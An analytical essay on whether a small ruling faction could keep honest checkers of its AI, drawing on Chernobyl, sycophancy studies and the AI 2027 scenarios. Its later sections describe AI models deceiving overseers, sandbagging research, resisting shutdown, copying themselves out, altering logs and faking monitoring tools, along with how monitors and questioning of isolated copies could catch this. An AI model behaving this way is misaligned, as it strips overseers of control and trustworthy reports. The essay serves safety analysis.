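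Soviet engineers had the skill to fix the reactor. Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the industry announced its main safety measures, which included keeping the control rods partly lowered. It had received similar proposals years earlier.

The leadership's discussion that July gives some idea of what had stopped the warning. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev took notes, published as *Chernyaev’s Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986). Asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable, Gennady Shasharin of the energy ministry replied, "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers." He said there had been great resistance, including from the president of the Academy of Sciences, and that another ministry was demanding more nuclear power by 2000. According to the Politburo's own record, the pay of the director and other staff also depended on how much electricity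 the plant produced.

Critics also had reason to be careful. Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, had questioned building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. Gorbachev recalled that officials had called him incompetent and humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign journalists. Dollezhal's warning was about where to build reactors, not about the rods, but other engineers could see what had happened to one of the most eminent people in their field.

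Gorbachev told the meeting that correct and timely information would have prevented the accident. He then proposed a strict reprimand for Shasharin, who had just admitted knowing about the danger. He also wanted to remove a deputy minister who insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Since both admitting the danger and defending the reactor could bring punishment, an official in the room might have decided that it was safest to keep any opinion off the record.

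Chernobyl is weaker evidence about the effects of fear than it first appears. The IAEA blames poor communication, pressure to produce electricity and a regulator that was not independent, though it also criticises the operators for changing the test on the spot. Until 1984 the nuclear regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. These problems can arise without terror, and democracies have also ignored engineers' warnings. The case does show that a serious warning can easily be lost, even when several institutions have it in writing. A faction could have the same problems, and fear would make them worse.

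### Whether AI advisers would be more candid

An AI adviser might have prevented the Chernobyl accident. It could have compared the findings from 1975, 1976 and 1983 with the operating instructions and told the minister that the instructions did not account for a known danger. It would have had no production bonus or rank to lose. An adviser that reads every file would be a real improvement for a leader whose officials hide things from him.

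AI systems can also report wrongdoing without being asked. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press. A faction would presumably train its AI to report officials to the leader but never to report the leader.

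Developers often train AI models on people's approval, and people like to hear that they are right. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People also rated flattering answers as better and put more trust in the model that gave them. A leader choosing between two advisers might well make the same mistake and trust the one who flatters more.

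Flattery affects technical answers too. BrokenMath, also from 2025, tested whether models would try to prove competition problems that had been altered to be false. GPT-5, the best of the models, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. A leader who asks his AI to confirm that the new model is loyal is making a similar request. Newer models may do better, but a false theorem is easier to recognise than a false claim about an AI's goals.

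Training can discourage an AI adviser from criticizing a leader, much as seeing a colleague arrested discourages an official. If the leader marks down answers that annoy him, later versions of the adviser will give fewer of them. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that such an adviser might give him bad news if it predicted that he would reward it for doing so, and hide the same news if it predicted that he wouldn't.

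The faction could test for flattery with little effort. One official could tell the adviser that he hopes a system is safe, and another could tell a fresh copy that he hopes to prove it dangerous. If the two copies reach different verdicts on the same evidence, the faction has little reason to trust either. The test would work less well against an adviser with hidden goals, which might report every corrupt minister accurately and give the same reassuring answer about itself to everyone who asked.

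### Two warnings that got through in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before its planned launch. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision.

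An earlier warning at OpenAI had failed. In April 2025 some of its testers thought a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the measured results looked good and the company released it. The model flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The researchers who gave the 2026 warning could point to tests on which the new model did worse than the old one, which probably made their warning harder to dismiss than the testers' impression, though outsiders know only what the company and reporters have disclosed.

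OpenAI could also afford to act on the warning, because it could keep selling its existing models while it worked on the next one. OpenAI says it had recently paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

The other case involved METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and they made the company's monitoring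 look weaker than the published evidence did.

Anthropic chose to give its critics material that made it look worse, and METR published a judgement that the company must have disliked. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic's managers, so they risked much less than an employee would. But Anthropic decided how much they could see, and a company can more easily accept a review that agrees with its main conclusion than one that rejects it.

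### Which channels a faction would keep

A faction would probably keep an internal testing team, and might let the team set pass marks before each new model is finished. Setting the marks in advance protects people who report a failure, because they are applying the leader's own rule and don't have to accuse anyone. The leader can still waive the rule, and nobody else in a dictatorship can stop him. By contrast, OpenAI's managers had to consider customers, employees, competitors and possible regulation if they released a model their own researchers called unsafe.

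An outside audit is harder to keep. The faction could hire foreign experts to report to the leader in private, which would give him most of the information without the embarrassment of a published report. But he would have to let them see the AI's worst behaviour and then go home with that knowledge. If he kept them in the country, they would be in the same position as his own checkers. A private report is also easier to ignore than a published one, since nobody else will ask what he did about it.

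The faction would almost certainly suppress leaks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model only after the Journal had reported it, and in *AI 2027* the public learns of the AI's misalignment from a leaked memo. A leader who shut down the press would lose a source of information about his own officials. Gorbachev complained that his government had first heard about Chernobyl's radioactive cloud from Sweden, although an official at the meeting disputed this. Swedish instruments could detect Soviet radiation, but no foreign instrument can detect a hidden goal in a model that never leaves the faction's data centres.

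Whistleblowers face retaliation even in free countries. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported on such agreements. In 2025, California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. That rule might have kept the 1983 warning about the RBMK reactor from being forgotten. Such a law works only if courts can rule against the people in charge.

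Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* points out that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. This helps plotters while they are seizing power, but afterwards it leaves fewer people who could notice something strange and tell them.

### Protecting the people who warn

A sensible ruler might see all this and protect critics of his AI. If the AI could overthrow him, an engineer who finds its hidden goal may be saving his life. He therefore has a much stronger motive to listen than Soviet leaders had in 1983, when a bad reactor endangered the people living near it more than it endangered them. He could jail people for criticizing his rule, or even for political jokes, and still reward anyone who reported a fault in the AI.

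The ruler will find it hard to convince the engineer that she will be safe if she speaks. He has every reason to promise this beforehand, but afterward he has her information, and she knows how to defeat the system that protects him. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties would punish a democratic government for breaking such a promise, but a faction that has removed them can offer only its word. In Egorov and Sonin's models, rulers avoid able people because they fear rivals, and the same fear gives this ruler a reason to break his promise.

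A reputation for rewarding people who report faults could partly replace the protection of the courts. The faction tests its checkers with planted faults, and it could publicly and immediately reward everyone who reports one. After fifty such rewards, people might believe that reporting is safe. This would be easy to do, and the faction would probably hear about many ordinary defects. But reporting a planted fault embarrasses nobody, because the leader knows it is there. A real report that he has entrusted the country to a disloyal machine would embarrass him, and the engineer will have seen few examples of how he reacts to one. If he punishes a single person for such a report, the others may remember it longer than the fifty rewards.

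He could also protect the engineer in advance, for instance by moving her family and money abroad before she starts work. He could then no longer punish her through them, so she would have more reason to believe him. But he would also have less hold over her if she decided to betray him, so an insecure ruler would hesitate to do it.

Anonymous reporting would avoid the need for trust, but it works badly in a small group. An anonymous warning from a company with thousands of engineers could have come from any of hundreds of people. If the faction has let only three people examine the system, the security chief has three suspects, and all three know this when they decide whether to report a problem.

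## How AI could end up in control behind a ruler

A misaligned AI that nobody has stopped can take control without overthrowing the ruler. He can stay in office and sign every decree while the AI decides what most of them say. Finnveden found this case hard to classify in 2025.

Human officials have governed from behind a ruler before. For about sixty years before 751, the chief officials of the Frankish kings, called mayors of the palace, governed in the kings' name. The biographer Einhard wrote that the king sat on his throne, received ambassadors, and recited answers his officials had taught him. Einhard had reason to exaggerate, because he served Charlemagne, whose father had been a mayor and deposed the last of these kings. The mayors kept the kings because people were used to obeying a king. An AI would have a similar reason to keep a ruler, since soldiers and officials might refuse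 orders that openly came from a machine.

A ruler has lost control of something when a different order from him would not have changed the outcome. He might still choose his ministers but be unable to cut the AI's electricity supply, because each time he tries, something delays the work or makes it look impractical.

### Four jobs that could put AI in control

A busy faction would gladly let AI draft options for the ruler, run security, design new models and report on how AI is behaving.

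An AI that drafts a ruler's options needs little more than his trust to steer his decisions. Suppose he asks how to deal with an electricity shortage, and the AI offers three plans, all of which keep its data centres powered. He thinks about them for an hour and picks one. The AI hasn't lied, but it has left out every plan that would have weakened it. A capable checker could counter this fairly easily by having a person or an unrelated model write a plan before anyone sees the AI's list.

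An AI that runs the faction's security can influence who gets to check it. Suppose ten of the faction's fifty checkers secretly write to relatives in exile, and three of those ten are close to discovering the AI's hidden goal. If the AI reports only those three, every accusation is true, and the ruler arrests the people he most needs. Someone could notice the pattern by comparing the three with the seven the AI did not report, but only with records the AI cannot edit. The faction would have to set up those records before giving the AI this job.

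To carry its goals into the next model, the AI would have to work out how to give a model particular goals, which its own developers failed to do, and it would have to hide the work. This is probably the best stage at which to stop the AI, because the work leaves traces in code and training data that people can examine. Checkers could also stop the project and build the next model from material the AI has never touched. They would need much more skill than someone drafting an alternative plan for the power supply.

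An AI that reports on its own behaviour can mislead the people reading the reports only if they have no other good source. Tests with planted faults, or a reviewer model that the AI has never had access to, could contradict its reports. As a last resort, people could cut the power, but this works only while humans loyal to the ruler control the power switches and he can govern without the AI.

### The path in AI 2027

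*AI 2027* describes these steps in detail. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, begins removing people in May 2027, when the government demands security clearances. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work. By June, when the best human researchers propose an idea, the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. By September, the staff can barely follow what is happening.

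The newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training was meant to teach honesty, but outside a few checkable subjects, that part could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 tries to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It runs the company's cybersecurity and is designing its successor, which it plans to align to itself.

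An older model, Agent-3, finds the first evidence against Agent-4. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of the network's internal patterns also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The probes produce false alarms, so none of this is proof. The safety researchers write a memo asking the company to go back to Agent-3 while they investigate. The executives hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

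In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies demand a pause, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The story then splits into two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise in aligning very advanced AI. The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved at weekly intervals and ask each the same questions about its research. All of them claim the work is too complicated for humans. But the researchers know the subject well enough to ask about details, and the isolated versions can't agree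 on a story, so they tell contradictory lies. The researchers find that Agent-4 had learned to understand the inside of neural networks and was hiding this so that it could control its successor's goals. The company shuts it down.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives the humans a tool for reading AI thoughts that passes all their tests but falsely shows Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. The monitoring continues, but an obsolete model does most of it, because the company can't justify spending more on running newer monitors than on running Agent-5 itself.

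Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in late 2027, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it keeps making itself useful. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, which the authorities almost always give. Leaders keep their posts long after they have stopped deciding anything important. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after humans lost any plausible chance of controlling it.

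### What fails without the missing people

Either ending would have become the other if two of the ten committee members had changed their votes. In the ending where humans keep control, they rely on several groups that a faction would probably have removed or frightened.

| Step that saves the humans | What it needs | Under a faction |
|---|---|---|
| Tests flag odd behaviour | Mostly AI monitors and probes | Could still work |
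| Researchers write a memo | Specialists willing to accuse the company's best model | Doubtful if there are three of them and all are suspects |
| The public finds out | A whistleblower and a free press | Fails |
| The committee slows down | Members who can outvote the rest | Depends on one leader |
| Outsiders question the AI | Several dozen experts | Fails unless the faction uses people it distrusts |
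| The company shuts the AI down | A way to carry on without it | Difficult if the AI runs the police |

More questioners are more likely to catch an AI's lie, because nobody knows beforehand which question will expose it. Suppose each expert independently has a 3% chance of asking that question. Three experts would then have a 9% chance of exposing the AI, ten would have a 26% chance, and fifty would have a 78% chance. Real experts often think of the same questions, so adding people would help less than this, though outsiders with different training would reduce the overlap.

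A faction could keep some of this protection. Questioning isolated copies of the AI takes few resources, and prisoners or well-paid opponents could do it under guard. They would have little reason to cover for the AI, and the transcripts would show contradictions that a layman could follow. OpenBrain's purge did not prevent the memo, but that purge was much milder than one a frightened usurper might order.

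A dictator can also act without winning a vote. In the story's ending where the Americans race ahead, China's leader is genuinely scared by the argument that AI is misaligned and offers large concessions for a pause. The elected American president, whose side is winning, turns him down. But China's leader is behind in the race, so he has much less to lose from a pause than a faction that holds the lead.

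Kokotajlo has broadened his 2025 call for outside testing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he argued in July that AI companies should be open about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that outside groups could check their work. A faction that did this would have many more people questioning its work, including its enemies.

### If the AI resists

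Agent-4 gives in rather easily when the committee votes to slow down. It handles the company's cybersecurity, yet it doesn't stop people from locking its memory or questioning its copies. It may be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee may have acted before it could react. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe this ending's technical assumptions as "optimistic" in a note quoted in *AI 202X*.

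A variant from early 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other. The rival model becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it draws attention to the rival's most suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned.

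By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Chinese researchers ask their own AI to help interpret the American results. They don't know that this AI is cooperating with Agent-4, and it steers them towards doubting the tests. They still freeze the stolen copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 copies itself elsewhere first.

In the variant, a rival AI finds the truth and a government acts on it, which supports keeping several unrelated models. The variant also suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks if people need one of the AIs under suspicion to explain the evidence. A faction with few experts would often be in the same position as the Chinese researchers.

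### The company head who cannot tell

A companion story to *AI 2027* ends with a human in control. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will take his company away, so he decides to make its AI secretly loyal to him. He lacks the skill to do this himself and is afraid to ask his engineers, so he asks a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations.

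The copy needs access to certain databases and computers, and it needs some of the company's monitors switched off. The executive pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to grant the access he lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then corrupt the training data for Agent-4, which passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. When the government sets up its oversight committee, the members believe they share control. Suspicious rival executives have their own AIs audit Agent-5, which recognises the tests and passes them. The executive eventually governs from behind a powerless president, as Japan's shoguns did behind the emperors.

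The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. Its writers admit that these assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of instilling a goal they can't detect. They also point out that a loyal AI helping the executive and a misaligned AI exploiting him "look basically identical from the outside". The executive would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, which they suggest might deter some people.

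Good service from the AI does little to settle the ruler's doubts about it. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that the AI is exploiting him, and that an AI exploiting him would make a noticeable slip in 1% of months. Two years without a slip would lower the chance only from 20% to about 16%. He has also made better evidence harder to get by switching off monitors that might have caught Agent-3 planting a goal of its own. It makes no difference to the president whether the ruler or Agent-3 is in control.

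### Why one suspicious ruler may be easy to capture

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues more generally in his book *Nexus* (2024) that a dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a subordinate far more powerful than himself. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Harari thinks dictators are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid, and that whoever controls the ruler controls the empire.

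Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* contrasts dictatorships with the United States, where an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. If the AI needed to win over all seven, including the president, and had an independent 80% chance with each, it would succeed about 21% of the time. Under a dictator, it would need to win over only one man, so its chance of success would be 80%.

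The advantage of dispersed power depends on institutions getting their advice from different sources. When the race continues in *AI 2027*, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders all consult Agent-5, so dispersed power protects them much less than Harari's comparison suggests. Harari also recognises that AI could help dictators by processing the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet officials.

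Suspicion could also protect a ruler. In the transcribed conversation *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari said that such a takeover lacked only enough trust in the algorithm among people higher up. A paranoid ruler might never trust AI that much, and could refuse to let it near his guards or weapons. But a small faction has few people to rely on, so it is less free to refuse. Its leader might also fear engineers more than machines, because he has seen people betray their rulers but has never seen an AI do it.

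A paranoid ruler would be most tempted to use AI for surveillance. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of *Nexus*, explains that a system powerful enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat who built it. He might accept that risk because threats from people seem more immediate.

### How much a scenario can show

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These help to show that each event in the scenario could follow from the one before and that people under pressure might plausibly act as the characters do, but they cannot show that the scenario is likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare guessing what Agent-4 would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat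 later.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a story has eight steps and each is 80% likely given the previous ones, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. But an AI might reach the same position in many other ways, so a takeover could be more likely than any one story about it.

The scenarios are more useful for showing which events depend on which people. Someone has to write the memo, a newspaper has to publish the leak, and the questioning requires experts who understand the answers. These dependencies could hold even if the dates are wrong and the AI behaves quite differently.

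### If the AI is loyal, harmless or easy to catch

The AI might be aligned, and so loyal to the faction. The ruler could then hand over all four jobs without losing control. A loyal AI could also do much of the checking that people can't, including checking that its successors are loyal. The faction would therefore need human checkers most for the model it captured at the start, which would probably be easier to understand than later ones. If the previous developers had examined that model properly, the faction might inherit a system that is safe to build on.

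If the faction retrained its inherited AI model to serve one man, the previous developers' test results would no longer apply, and the engineers who knew how to repeat the tests might have left. A cautious ruler could keep the original model and compare the two, which would reveal at least some of the changes.

A minor fault in one AI can lead to a dangerous one in the next model it helps to train, particularly if nobody else is checking. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is misaligned, but it isn't plotting against anybody. It tends to do what looks good to its overseers, and a faction could live with that, though it would make some bad decisions as a result. But Agent-3 also helps to train Agent-4. It tries to align Agent-4 properly and fails, partly because it can't tell a real success from an apparent one.

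In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 thinks in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say misalignment would be much easier to notice if advanced AI still reasoned mostly in honest English. After the committee slows down, OpenBrain builds a model that does. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without people finding out. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. A faction without a close rival could probably accept the slower research, and a few checkers would be far more useful if they could read what the AI was thinking.

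### The assumptions that matter most

Several things would have to be true together for an undetected fault to end in AI control:

- The AI has a lasting goal that conflicts with the ruler's, and its copies and successors share it.
- It can recognise most tests and wait for years if necessary.
- The ruler gives it the four jobs before anyone has examined it properly.
- No person or unrelated model outside its influence can both find the problem and convince the ruler.
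- The ruler can't run the country without it, or it has enough robots and weapons to stop him from switching it off.

The shortage of trusted checkers mainly affects the third and fourth of these. It also makes the last more likely, since a faction with few supporters has fewer people to guard the power switches or replace the AI in an emergency. It has much less effect on whether the AI has a dangerous goal, although careless retraining could create one.

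Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has such a goal. If good checkers would have a 50% chance of discovering it in time, the chance that the AI has the goal and escapes detection is 2.5%. If the faction's checkers would have only a 10% chance of discovering it, that figure rises to 4.5%. With no checkers at all it would be 5%, and it could go higher only if the faction made the AI more likely to be misaligned.
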